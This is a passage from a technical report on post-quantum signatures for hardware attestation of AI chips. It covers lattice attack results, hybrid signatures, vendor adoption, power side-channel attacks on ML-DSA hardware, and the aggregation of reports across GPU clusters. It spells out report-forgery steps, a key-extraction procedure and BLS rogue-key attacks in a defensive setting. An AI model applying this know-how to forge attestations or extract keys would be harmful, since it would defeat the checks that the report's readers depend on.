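NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. CIRG recommends continuing the move to those standards, because delay would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Anthropic has somewhat less long-term confidence in NIST's two module-lattice standards, ML-DSA and the key-exchange scheme ML-KEM, but still counts them among the strongest available.

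The most critical reaction came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A few hours before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He saw no imminent danger. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for unstructured lattices, and he never got a fully satisfying answer.

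Aaronson's later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), is more cautious. The computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on real systems may depend strongly on whether that dependence can be removed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether they will let it run with less computation at the sizes used in practice. A verifier therefore has no reason to distrust an ML-DSA signature made today, but a manufacturer about to fix a public key in silicon for 20 years has a much harder decision.

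Aaronson's preferred alternative, unstructured lattices, isn't available for attestation yet because none of the signature standards in the table uses them. HQC, the backup standard NIST has chosen, relies on different mathematics, but it's for exchanging keys, not signing. For signatures, the approved alternative to structured lattices is hashing.

Newer lattice signatures may also need more time for study. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating.

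### Attacks that need no quantum computer

In its first footnote, CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which it treats as separate from Anthropic's work. These attacks run on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

In a standard type of logic puzzle, the solver has to set N true-or-false variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the hardest of these puzzles take time that grows exponentially with N, like 2^(cN) for some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI system disproved it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the announcement to 26 October and notes that OpenAI published both the proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Many problems in cryptography can be rewritten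 as these puzzles, so a faster method for the puzzles can give a faster attack.

The footnote doesn't name the attacks, but one document that fits the description is Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It starts with a simple case in which every coefficient of the secret is 0 or 1:

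1. The attacker replaces the modulus with a smaller power of two, which leaves r bits of each number but still determines the secret.
2. The attacker writes the polynomial multiplication as a network of true-or-false values with about N = mnr connections, where m is the number of equations used.
3. A theorem from the preprints on OpenAI's result then solves the network in time 2^O(N/√log N).

Dividing by √log N makes the attack subexponential but doesn't reduce the exponent much. For one equation with n = 256 and r = 5, N is 1,280 and √log N is about 3.2, so the attack takes roughly 2⁴⁰⁰ steps if the hidden constant is 1. Trying every secret would take 2²⁵⁶. The attack is faster only for enormous n, and Smart concludes that the numbers are too large to calculate where it would overtake existing attacks. It would also need further assumptions to apply to ML-DSA, because ML-DSA has a prime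 modulus and secrets from −2 to 2.

There has been a similar advance on unstructured lattices, by a different method. Hu (2026) proves in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that certain versions of LWE can be solved in 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) time. The divisor in the exponent, ln ln n, is only about 1.9 for n = 1,000, and the analysis doesn't directly cover module lattices. These results are a reason to keep following research on both kinds of lattice, but they don't change which one a chip should use in 2026.

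### Larger parameters and hash-based roots

CIRG advises users to pick the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-DSA, that is ML-DSA-87, which El-Hadedy and Hwu note is also the version the NSA requires for national security systems. Its signatures are 2,207 bytes longer than those of ML-DSA-44. It also has a higher rank, k, and Anthropic's attack requires so much computation because of the rank. If k² were the right polynomial, going from k = 4 to k = 8 would raise the work required from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Both amounts are already far beyond what is practical, so the extra margin would matter only if somebody improved the attack. If the improvement removed the dependence on rank, a higher rank would add little protection.

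A hash-based root gives a different kind of protection because it doesn't rely on lattices. It also adds almost no new assumption. An attestation report already identifies firmware and models by their hashes, so if someone could reverse those hashes or match them at will, the report would be worthless whatever signature it carried. ML-DSA and ECDSA also hash the message before signing it. Lattices are one more thing that can fail, so it makes sense not to rely on them for the root key, which nobody can replace.

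Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, partly because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. That is sensible for a website, which can switch schemes in a few weeks if ML-DSA starts to look weaker, but a chip designer has to decide years ahead, and a hash-based firmware key adds very little overhead.

### What a hybrid signature protects against

A hybrid signature consists of two signatures from different mathematical families on the same message, and a verifier accepts it only if both are valid. A forger therefore has to break both schemes. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different foundations. Two combinations are plausible for a chip:

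| What goes wrong | P-384 with ML-DSA-87 | ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer breaks elliptic curves | ML-DSA still protects the report | Both schemes still hold |
| Someone breaks ML-DSA on an ordinary computer | P-384 still protects the report, until a large quantum computer exists | SLH-DSA still protects the report |
| A quantum computer breaks both elliptic curves and ML-DSA | A forger can sign anything | SLH-DSA still protects the report |
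| An attacker extracts both keys from the chip | A forger can sign anything | A forger can sign anything |
| Size of one hybrid signature | 4,723 bytes | 34,419 bytes |
| Keys and signatures in an H100-style chain | 34,367 bytes | 182,719 bytes |

Adding P-384 to ML-DSA-87 makes the chain only 2.6% larger. During the next few years, the extra signature would protect against a new mathematical attack on lattices or a bug in new ML-DSA software. Once somebody has a large quantum computer, it adds almost no protection, because the report then relies on ML-DSA alone.

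That could happen sooner than expected for some curves, even without a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that the discoveries behind the US government's warning are weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The two companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they haven't named the affected schemes.

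The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, that ordinary computers can carry out the attack, and that P-384 might do as a stopgap (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. If Valsorda is right, the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid should use P-384 rather than P-256, though that half may already be weaker than expected if Prince's broader warning is right. ML-DSA still protects the report in either case, which is a good reason to add it soon.

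Combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA protects against every mathematical failure in the table, but using both on every report is hard to justify. SLH-DSA is enough by itself if it's secure, so adding ML-DSA mainly protects against bugs. Pairing ML-DSA with LMS on firmware makes more sense. If the manufacturer loses count of its LMS signatures and exposes the key, a forger still can't install false firmware without breaking ML-DSA. The two signatures take up 7,135 bytes, less than the smallest SLH-DSA signature, but the chip needs code for both schemes in its read-only memory.

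Hybrid signatures don't protect against the attacks that researchers have carried out on attestation. An attacker who can extract one key from a chip with an interposer can probably extract the second, and a successful DDRop attack would make the chip put two valid signatures on a false measurement. A hybrid's protection is also lost if the verifier accepts reports with only one signature so that older chips still work, because a forger who has broken that signature scheme can leave the other signature out.

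### Making algorithms replaceable

CIRG also recommends agility, meaning systems that let people quickly replace a scheme that fails. Otto reports that the NSA asked for the same in its December advice. After a year in which AI models found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography, it's risky to assume that any one scheme will last as long as a chip.

A manufacturer can safely change a chip's attestation signature scheme only if the firmware verification key in the chip's read-only memory remains secure, because that key can't be changed. If ML-DSA is broken in 2033, the manufacturer can release firmware that signs reports with another scheme, but this helps only if the firmware key doesn't also use ML-DSA. With a hash-based firmware key, the chip can still verify updates, so the manufacturer can replace every scheme that depends on it.

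The hardware must also be able to support a new signature scheme. A circuit built to speed up ML-DSA can't compute a scheme designed later, so the chip needs a general processor that can run the new code, even if it's slower. The processor also needs enough protected memory, because a buffer that fits a 4,627-byte signature would be far too small for SLH-DSA-256s.

The new attestation key also needs a certificate, and one signed by the old ML-DSA identity key can't be trusted once attackers can forge that key's signatures. One solution is to give each chip a second, hash-based identity key at the factory and reserve it for this purpose. The chip would use this key only a handful of times, so LMS with a very small tree would be enough, provided the chip permanently stores a count of the signatures made with it.

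Verifiers then have to stop accepting the old scheme. A device that supports three schemes is only as secure as the weakest one its verifier still accepts, and an attacker who controls the connection will try to get both sides to use that one. The hospital's policy needs a list of accepted signature schemes, just as it needs a minimum firmware version, and someone has to remove a scheme from the list as soon as it fails.

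## How far have chips and attestation protocols adopted post-quantum signatures?

As of December 2026, some chips check their firmware with post-quantum signatures, and the main standards allow such signatures on attestation reports. Reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips still appear to use elliptic-curve signatures. Firmware is the right place to start, but someone with a quantum computer could still forge a report by attacking the older signatures on it and its certificates.

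### One old signature is enough

Suppose a manufacturer updates a GPU to sign its reports with ML-DSA but keeps the ECDSA identity key that certifies the attestation key. Someone with a quantum computer can then forge a report without attacking ML-DSA at all:

1. They read the public identity key in the chip's certificate and compute the private key.
2. They generate an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop.
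3. They use the identity key to sign a certificate for the laptop's key.
4. When the hospital sends the nonce 91d4, the laptop signs a report containing 91d4 and the approved measurements.

The hospital sees a valid ML-DSA signature under valid certificates. A post-quantum root key wouldn't help, because the forger uses the chip's real identity certificate and needs no new signature from the root key.

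The same goes for signatures made outside the chip, such as those on reference values and tokens from verification services. These should be the easiest to replace, because the manufacturer creates them on its own servers.

### Firmware checks

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust whose boot code served as the DICE example, has one of the most complete public designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. According to CHIPS Alliance's roadmap, version 1.0 (February 2024) could check LMS signatures on firmware. Version 2.0 (April 2025) added ML-DSA-87 and Adams Bridge, a circuit that computes it.

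In version 2.1, the manufacturer sets a fuse that selects either ML-DSA-87 or LMS. The boot code then requires the firmware to carry both that signature and a P-384 signature, which makes the check hybrid. Unlocking debugging on a finished chip also requires two signatures, P-384 and ML-DSA.

The LMS option suits a manufacturer that wants to avoid lattice-based signatures in its firmware check. Its signatures are 1,620 bytes long because Caliptra uses shorter, 192-bit hashes. Each key has a 15-level tree, so it can sign 32,768 releases. The chip supports up to 32 of these keys, and the manufacturer can revoke them one at a time.

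OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, uses SLH-DSA. The boot code in its first production chip, Earl Grey, can require firmware to have an SLH-DSA signature as well as a P-256 one. Earl Grey is a small security chip, though, and its attestation certificates still use ECDSA.

NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network adapter is the clearest case of adoption among parts made for AI servers. NVIDIA says the adapter's secure boot and firmware updates use a hybrid of post-quantum and traditional cryptography, with the root of trust's key stored in fuses. According to the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2025), this follows CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms, so the post-quantum half is presumably ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS.

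Intel began introducing quantum-resistant checks on microcode in 2023, according to its *Post Quantum Cryptography Readiness*. For server processors, the document lists the Xeon 6 models with P-cores (Intel's faster type of core). AMD doesn't appear to have announced anything similar for the security processor behind SEV-SNP. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have said which signature schemes its GPUs' boot code accepts.

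### What the protocols allow

SPDM, the protocol a driver uses to authenticate a GPU, gained post-quantum signatures in version 1.4, which the industry group DMTF published on 15 May 2025 (DMTF, 2025). This version supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA at every security level, as well as ML-KEM for key exchange, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. The July 2025 release of libspdm, DMTF's open-source implementation, still conformed only to versions 1.0 to 1.3 (DMTF, 2025).

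Hardware is further behind. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the ConnectX-9 and the NVLink 6 switch chip attest with SPDM 1.1, and the ConnectX-9's datasheet also lists version 1.2. Neither version supports post-quantum signatures, so although a ConnectX-9 can reject firmware forged with a quantum computer, it can't give a verifier a standard report with a post-quantum signature.

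The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in many computers that stores keys and signs boot measurements. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group released a specification that lets TPMs use ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys. An endorsement key needs an encryption-type scheme because it identifies a TPM by decrypting a challenge. The group also added commands that pass a long message to the TPM in pieces, because the TPM's ML-DSA signing works on the whole message rather than on a precomputed hash.

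DICE needs less change because it derives each layer's secret with one-way functions, which quantum computers barely weaken. Only the key pairs and certificates have to be replaced. Caliptra 2.1, as specified by CHIPS Alliance, computes two separate seeds from each layer's secret, one for a P-384 key and one for an ML-DSA-87 key. Someone who recovers the P-384 private key learns nothing useful about the ML-DSA-87 seed.

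Each of the two keys has its own certificate chain. At each layer, the P-384 key signs the next P-384 certificate and the ML-DSA key signs the next ML-DSA certificate. As with any hybrid, the hospital has to require that both chains and both signatures over its nonce are valid.

### What CPUs and GPUs sign with today

On an Intel server, a quoting enclave signs the TDX quote, and Intel's documentation of the quote format specifies ECDSA for the signature. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes a certificate chain that ends at Intel's own authority. Intel (2026) says it was the first CPU vendor to build "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" into its platforms, but the features it has described are for microcode and memory encryption. It has promised full post-quantum compliance in all new platforms by 2030.

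AMD's SEV-SNP reports currently use ECDSA, and AMD doesn't appear to have published a plan to replace it. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* lists two AMD certificates above the one for the key that signs these reports.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, updated in March 2026, covers the switch trays in its GB200 systems and lists P-384 as the only signature option for all five components that attest. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced a post-quantum option for GPU reports either, and the post-quantum cryptography section of the ConnectX-9 manual reads "TBD".

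| Product | Firmware check | Attestation report and certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 2.1 (a design for other chips) | P-384 with ML-DSA-87 or LMS | P-384 and ML-DSA-87, in separate chains |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | P-256, optionally with SLH-DSA | ECDSA |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 | Hybrid, exact scheme not named | P-384 |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Nothing published | Elliptic curves; no change announced |
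| Intel Xeon 6 with P-cores | Quantum-resistant for microcode | ECDSA |
| AMD SEV-SNP processors | Nothing published | ECDSA; no change announced |
| TPMs under the 2026 specification | Upgrades must be quantum-safe | ML-DSA allowed |

It's hard to tell from public documents which chips contain Caliptra 2. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of the new version, reports broad adoption of Caliptra but doesn't name any chips. Chip designs take years to reach customers, so few AI accelerators on sale in 2026 are likely to include a design released in 2025.

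### Upgrading chips already sold

The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) distinguishes "PQC-ready" TPMs, which already meet the new requirements, from "PQC-upgradable" TPMs, which can meet them through an update. The update process must itself be quantum-safe. This distinction is useful for other chips too. The group warns that a PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the rest of the computer ready. In August 2026, it wasn't yet certifying TPMs against the new requirements.

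For a chip that passes this test, the manufacturer could move attestation to a new key like this:

1. It releases firmware that derives an ML-DSA key from a secret in the chip's fuses.
2. The chip signs the new public key, together with a nonce from the manufacturer, using its old ECDSA identity key.
3. The manufacturer checks that signature and issues a post-quantum certificate for the new key.
4. Verifiers stop accepting the old chain.

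The second step has to happen before anyone can break ECDSA. It also doesn't undo an earlier theft, because someone who has already stolen the identity key can enrol their own ML-DSA key.

In the first step, the firmware must use a secret that a quantum computer can't recover from public keys. If it derived the ML-DSA key from the old elliptic-curve private key, an attacker who recovered the old key with a quantum computer could derive the new one too. AMD's chips look better placed because, as Shen and Qin describe, they derive their signing keys from a separate root seed, which nobody can calculate from the public keys. Milan processors are still vulnerable, since an attacker can extract their seed. The H100 has an elliptic-curve identity key in its fuses, and NVIDIA hasn't said whether firmware could use another secret.

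Intel's quoting enclave is software, so Intel could probably replace it and certify new keys. On Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, the quantum-resistant microcode check would help protect that update. Intel doesn't list the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons as having this check, though many TDX servers use those processors.

The ConnectX-9 adapter's chain of six certificates mixes replaceable and fixed parts. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the top three are in the device's software image, the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory, and the adapter creates the bottom two every time it starts. A firmware update could presumably change the other five, but an elliptic-curve certificate in the fourth position would still leave the chain open to the attack with the laptop. Customers can load their own certificate chains into other slots, which might avoid the problem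 if new firmware could sign with a matching post-quantum key.

### Speed, space and message size

ML-DSA is fast enough in dedicated hardware for any likely attestation workload. *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) gives these figures for Adams Bridge running ML-DSA-87. The times assume the 600 MHz clock its designers quote.

| Operation | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a key pair | 15,530 | 0.03 ms |
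| Sign, on average | 139,150 | 0.23 ms |
| Verify | 18,770 | 0.03 ms |

Each signing attempt succeeds 26% of the time, so a signature takes about four attempts on average. About 1% of signatures need 16 or more attempts, which take roughly a millisecond.

The circuit is big for a security component. It occupies 0.114 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, including 57 kilobytes of memory, and Saarinen says that other protected ML-DSA circuits are only 10–30% of that size. That size could be a problem for a cheap controller, but the circuit would take up only about 0.01% of a chip as large as the H100. Saarinen estimates that it has about 3 million logic gates, whereas Bryankel counts 1,640,145 for the whole Caliptra 2.1 subsystem. The two are probably counting different things, since Saarinen's figure is a rough conversion from area.

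Chips without a circuit for ML-DSA have to run it in software, where memory can be the main constraint. The public grid A in ML-DSA-87 has 56 polynomials, which take about 57 kilobytes at four bytes per coefficient. Software can save memory by generating A in pieces, but this is somewhat slower. The private key is 4,896 bytes, but Caliptra avoids storing it by keeping a 32-byte seed and regenerating the key whenever it signs.

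Boot code also has to handle much larger inputs. A Caliptra firmware package contains keys and signatures from both the manufacturer and the device's owner. With ML-DSA, these take up 14,824 bytes, including 384 bytes for the elliptic-curve keys and signatures. The space for a chip's certificate request grows from 512 bytes to 7,680.

Other parts of the system send commands to Caliptra through a buffer called a mailbox, which holds 16 kilobytes in version 2.1's subsystem mode. An ML-DSA-87 public key and signature fit easily, but an SLH-DSA-256s signature of 29,792 bytes would need more than one message. SPDM added messages for splitting long data into chunks in version 1.2, so a device limited to version 1.1 lacks them.

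D'Onghia and Lioy recommend that chips be able to change the signature scheme they use for their attestation reports. Adams Bridge fits this advice poorly because, as Saarinen points out, its first version supports only ML-DSA-87 and cannot be reprogrammed or patched.

### Stealing an ML-DSA key by measuring power

A secure signature scheme can still leak its key through the hardware that runs it. When a register in a chip changes value, each bit that flips uses a little power, which someone with physical access can measure. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh used such measurements to attack an October 2024 version of Adams Bridge that had no countermeasures against this kind of leak.

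They loaded the design onto a programmable chip, on a board made for power measurements, and connected an oscilloscope that took a reading every 6.4 nanoseconds. Their target was the product cs₁ in the signing equation z = y + cs₁, where s₁ is secret and anyone can work out c from the finished signature. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker has the circuit sign 10,000 different messages and records its power use each time.
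2. They pick one coefficient of the secret. The hardware multiplies polynomials in a transformed form, in which a coefficient can have any of 8,380,417 values.
3. For every possible value, they calculate the product with the known part of c and count how many bits would flip in the register that stores it.
4. They compare these predictions with the 10,000 recordings. The correct value should match best.

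Some wrong values match almost as well. For example, 3 × 5 is 1111 in binary and 6 × 5 is 11110, so both products contain four ones, and 3 and 6 look alike. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh therefore repeated the comparison on a second register, which holds a later result that differs between such pairs.

Caliptra has Adams Bridge clear its registers before each operation so that no old secrets remain. This also makes the attack easier, because the attacker knows that the register starts at zero and doesn't have to guess its previous contents.

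According to the abstract, 10,000 recordings are enough to extract Caliptra's ML-DSA keys. The experiments recovered only some of the 1,792 coefficients of s₁ in ML-DSA-87. The same method would probably find the rest, and anyone with all of s₁ can forge signatures. The reported 99.99% success rate seems to be a statistical confidence level for the coefficients tested, not the share of whole keys recovered. Still, comparable earlier attacks on ML-DSA hardware needed 66,000 to 70,000 recordings.

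In their scenario, the attacker loads different firmware to get different messages signed, because the chip issues a new certificate each time. That would be hard in practice, since the boot code rejects firmware without valid signatures. The attestation key looks like an easier target because the chip uses it to sign a new nonce for anyone who asks. At the average speed above, a chip could sign 10,000 reports in under three seconds, not counting other work.

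Karabulut and Azarderakhsh also argue that the attack would be much harder if Adams Bridge added fresh randomness to each signature, instead of always giving the same signature for the same message. This seems doubtful, because the signature would still reveal c. Randomness might even help the attacker, who would get a new c each time the chip signed the same message.

The experiment doesn't show that someone could do this to a GPU in a data centre. The programmable chip ran nothing else and had convenient places to attach probes, whereas a root of trust inside a GPU is surrounded by circuits that use far more power. But a dishonest owner could keep the rest of the GPU idle while taking the measurements.

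### Countermeasures and what still leaks

The usual defence is masking, which splits a secret into random parts. With the toy modulus of 97, a secret of 5 could become 61 and 41, which add up to 102 and leave a remainder of 5. The hardware multiplies each part by c separately and uses a new random split each time, so an attacker who measures the power used for one part learns nothing about the secret.

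Saarinen examined the release of May 2025, which masks the multiplication that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked and the first stage of the next step. The secret key is still unmasked when the circuit loads it, and key generation has no masking. Saarinen simulated the circuit rather than measuring a real chip, and counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle. Across 11,000 simulated signatures, runs with a fixed secret differed clearly from runs with random secrets. The difference was largest while the circuit was loading the key, with a test score of 185.5. Evaluators usually treat anything above 4.5 as a leak.

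A leak of this kind may not be enough to recover the key. A simulation, unlike a real chip, has no electrical noise, and Saarinen notes that Adams Bridge moves many bits at once, which makes each bit harder to pick out. The designers say key generation is safe from the earlier type of attack. But Caliptra regenerates the same key from the same seed for every signature, so an attacker could record that step thousands of times and average out the noise.

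Caliptra 2.1 contains a newer version, Adams Bridge 2.0. Bryankel says it has side-channel countermeasures but doesn't describe them, so outsiders would need to repeat Saarinen's test on it to check them. Elliptic-curve hardware can leak too, but Saarinen considers it much simpler to protect because it has basically one operation to mask, while ML-DSA needs about a dozen different masked components.

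Verifying a signature involves no secret key, but an attacker can try to disrupt the check. When Adams Bridge verifies a firmware signature, it returns 64 bytes rather than a pass-or-fail result, and Caliptra's firmware compares them with the first 64 bytes of the signature. Saarinen found that the circuit returned all zeros when it rejected a malformed signature early. A forger could therefore pass the comparison with a malformed signature that began with 64 zero bytes.

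In March 2025, Caliptra's developers added a firmware check that rejects signatures beginning with 64 zeros. Saarinen suggests that an attacker could skip the check by disturbing the processor at the right moment, for instance with a brief change in voltage. Nobody had demonstrated this by the May 2025 talk, partly because the firmware was unfinished. If the attack worked, false firmware would pass the ML-DSA check without anyone having broken ML-DSA, but it would still have to pass Caliptra's separate P-384 check before the chip would run it.

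Certification doesn't yet show whether a chip leaks secrets. US government testing of ML-DSA modules began in August 2024. According to Saarinen, it mainly checked that the modules produced correct outputs, and tests for leaks were slow to arrive. An inspector choosing hardware in 2026 would therefore need to ask for separate test results on attacks that use power measurements or induced faults.

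## How can reports from thousands of chips be combined?

Each report covers one chip, but the largest models need many. Suppose M is too big for one GPU, so the cloud company splits every layer across eight. Each GPU multiplies its share of the weights, then the GPUs exchange and add their partial results before starting the next layer. If one GPU runs altered firmware, it can put wrong numbers into every sum, even if the other seven produce accurate reports.

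The switches that connect the GPUs need to be measured too. According to NVIDIA, the switches in its Vera Rubin racks add up some of the GPUs' results to reduce traffic, so a switch with altered firmware could send wrong sums to GPUs that are all working correctly. One unmeasured part can undermine a claim about a whole training run, which may use thousands of GPUs.

### Attesting a server or a rack

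The H100's first confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out how to check such a server, and NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the results of one check:

1. The verification program counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode.
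2. It sends the same nonce to all eight GPUs and checks their reports.
3. If they pass, it sends a second nonce to the four switches and checks theirs.
4. It checks the topology, meaning that the devices are connected to each other in the expected way.
5. It sets the GPUs to their ready state.

One server therefore produces 12 reports, plus one from the CPU. NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink connections in this mode to make them faster, so someone who could reach the wires might alter data passing between two chips even if both have good reports. The mode also supports only one layout, an air-cooled server with all its GPUs and switches in one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

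In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the switches are on separate trays. Each tray provides five SPDM reports, which cover two switch chips and three supporting parts. It also provides a TPM report on the software that starts the tray's operating system. A management controller collects the SPDM reports. Each part signs its report with its own key, so the controller can withhold a report but can't change one. In one of the two ways to request these reports, the nonce is optional, and NVIDIA has the controller choose one if the requester doesn't, so an inspector should always supply it. The TPM's report arrives over a different connection and is signed with a different key, so the inspector also needs evidence that the TPM is in the same tray as the switches.

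NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the encrypted connections between them. NVIDIA says customers can check the processors, network adapters, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that it supplies. It can't supply the hash of a model it has never seen, so the owner of private weights presumably has to provide the reference value for them.

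A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 of these racks. NVIDIA's engineers are still working out how to attest so many parts as one system. One challenge Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed in a conference talk is binding the components together so that nobody can relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part.

### The size of 10,000 reports

If the 10,000 GPUs are in eight-GPU Hopper servers, there are 1,250 servers and 5,000 switches. With one CPU report per server, each round produces 16,250 reports. The table counts only the keys and signatures for the GPUs' reports, and it treats a full chain as four certificates.

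| What the inspector collects | P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, signatures only | 0.96 MB | 46 MB |
| One round with certificate chains | 8.6 MB | 335 MB |
| A day of hourly rounds, signatures only | 23 MB | 1.1 GB |
| A day of rounds every minute, signatures only | 1.4 GB | 67 GB |
| A day of rounds every minute with chains | 12 GB | 482 GB |

Only the bottom two certificates in each chain are specific to a chip, so storing each certificate once reduces the 335 MB to about 191 MB. After the first round, only new signatures need to be sent each minute, until a firmware update changes the attestation keys.

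The largest figure in the table is only about 45 megabits per second, while each Rubin GPU has a 1.6-terabit-per-second network connection. Checking the signatures is also quick. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (Lie and Marsh, 2026) puts ML-DSA verification at under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so one core could check 10,000 signatures in less than ten seconds.

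An inspector with a decent connection could collect and check every report. Combining the reports is more useful if many people need to check the same run, or if the company doesn't want to reveal every machine it owns. It also saves storage, since a year of ML-DSA-87 signatures at one round per minute takes up about 24 terabytes.

There are four main ways to combine reports, and each requires the inspector to trust something new:

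| Method | What the inspector receives | What the inspector also has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier checks every report and signs a summary | The summary and one signature | The verifier and its signing key |
| The company puts the reports in a Merkle tree | A 48-byte root hash, and any reports the inspector asks for | That the unopened reports are like the opened ones |
| The company merges the signatures into one | One aggregate signature, with a list of chips and what they signed | The mathematics of the aggregate scheme |
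| The company proves that it checked every signature | One short proof | The proof system and the program that did the checking |

### Summaries and samples

Intel's verification service already produces summaries, but only for up to eight GPUs per request. Checking 10,000 GPUs would take 1,250 requests, and somebody would still have to combine the results. The token the service returns lists every GPU's identity, nonce and detailed results. A larger summary should also keep a hash of each original report, so that an auditor can check the verifier's work later.

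The verifier could run inside a TEE and attest to its own code, which would let the inspector trust the code instead of the operator. But anyone who stole that machine's attestation key could forge the result for all 10,000 chips. Two verifiers on different manufacturers' processors would be safer.

With a Merkle tree, the inspector can check individual reports directly. The company hashes the 10,000 reports, builds the tree and sends the root. The tree needs 14 levels above the reports, since 2¹⁴ (16,384) is the smallest power of two that is at least 10,000. Proving that a report is in the tree therefore takes 14 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-384. The root prevents the company from changing the list after learning which reports the inspector wants to see, but it doesn't show that any report is valid.

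If 100 of the 10,000 reports are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample takes about 10 MB with ML-DSA-87, including certificates and tree hashes. But if only one report is bad, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling therefore supports a claim about most of the chips much better than a claim about all of them.

*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) compares Merkle trees with accumulators. An accumulator commits to any number of items in one value, and the proof that an item is included has a fixed size. The accumulators discussed in the paper rely on RSA or elliptic-curve pairings, which a quantum computer would break. The paper also suggests putting the Merkle root into an accumulator and signing the result. This seems to add little, because the accumulator would hold only the root, which is 48 bytes.

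### Adding signatures together

An aggregate signature merges many signatures into one, and anyone can do the merging without the private keys. The best-known scheme is BLS, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. It uses a pairing, a function e of two elliptic-curve points that follows the rule

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

A chip with private key x has the public key X = xG, as in ECDSA. To sign a message, the chip turns it into a curve point h and computes the signature xh. The verifier checks that e(xh, G) = e(h, X), which holds for a valid signature because both sides equal e(h, G)^x.

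Suppose two chips with private keys 3 and 5 sign the same message. Their signatures are 3h and 5h, which add up to 8h, and their public keys add up to 8G. The verifier checks that e(8h, G) = e(h, 8G). The same method works for 10,000 chips, and the combined signature is still a single point of 48 or 96 bytes, depending on the version. If the chips sign different messages, the verifier computes one pairing for each message and multiplies the results.

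Aggregation compresses only the signatures. The inspector still needs to know which chips signed and what they reported. An H100's 64 measurements take about 3 kilobytes if they use SHA-384, far more than a P-384 signature. The saving is therefore largest when all the chips have identical measurements and sign the same nonce.

BLS is also easy to misuse. *One For All* (Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues, 2025) describes the rogue-key attack. Say an honest chip's public key is 3G, and an attacker publishes 10G − 3G as their own. The two keys add up to 10G, so the attacker can sign for both with 10h, although the honest chip signed nothing. One defence is to make each signer prove that it knows its own private key, which the attacker can't do. A manufacturer could require this proof before certifying a chip's key. Another defence is to include each chip's public key in the message it signs, but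 then the chips no longer sign identical messages.

In the splitting-zero attack, the attacker chooses several keys that add up to zero, such as 7G and −7G. Their combined signature is valid for any message, so nobody can tell what those signers approved. The attack doesn't forge an honest chip's signature, but the draft internet standard for BLS had no defence against it when Hofmeier and colleagues wrote.

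Shor's algorithm breaks BLS just as it breaks ECDSA, and today's chips don't sign their reports with BLS, so adding it now would make little sense.

### Post-quantum replacements

ML-DSA has no built-in way to merge signatures. Lie and Marsh surveyed the alternatives for blockchains, where hundreds of computers sign the same block of transactions. They found no post-quantum scheme that matches everything BLS does.

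| Scheme | Signers | Approximate combined size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
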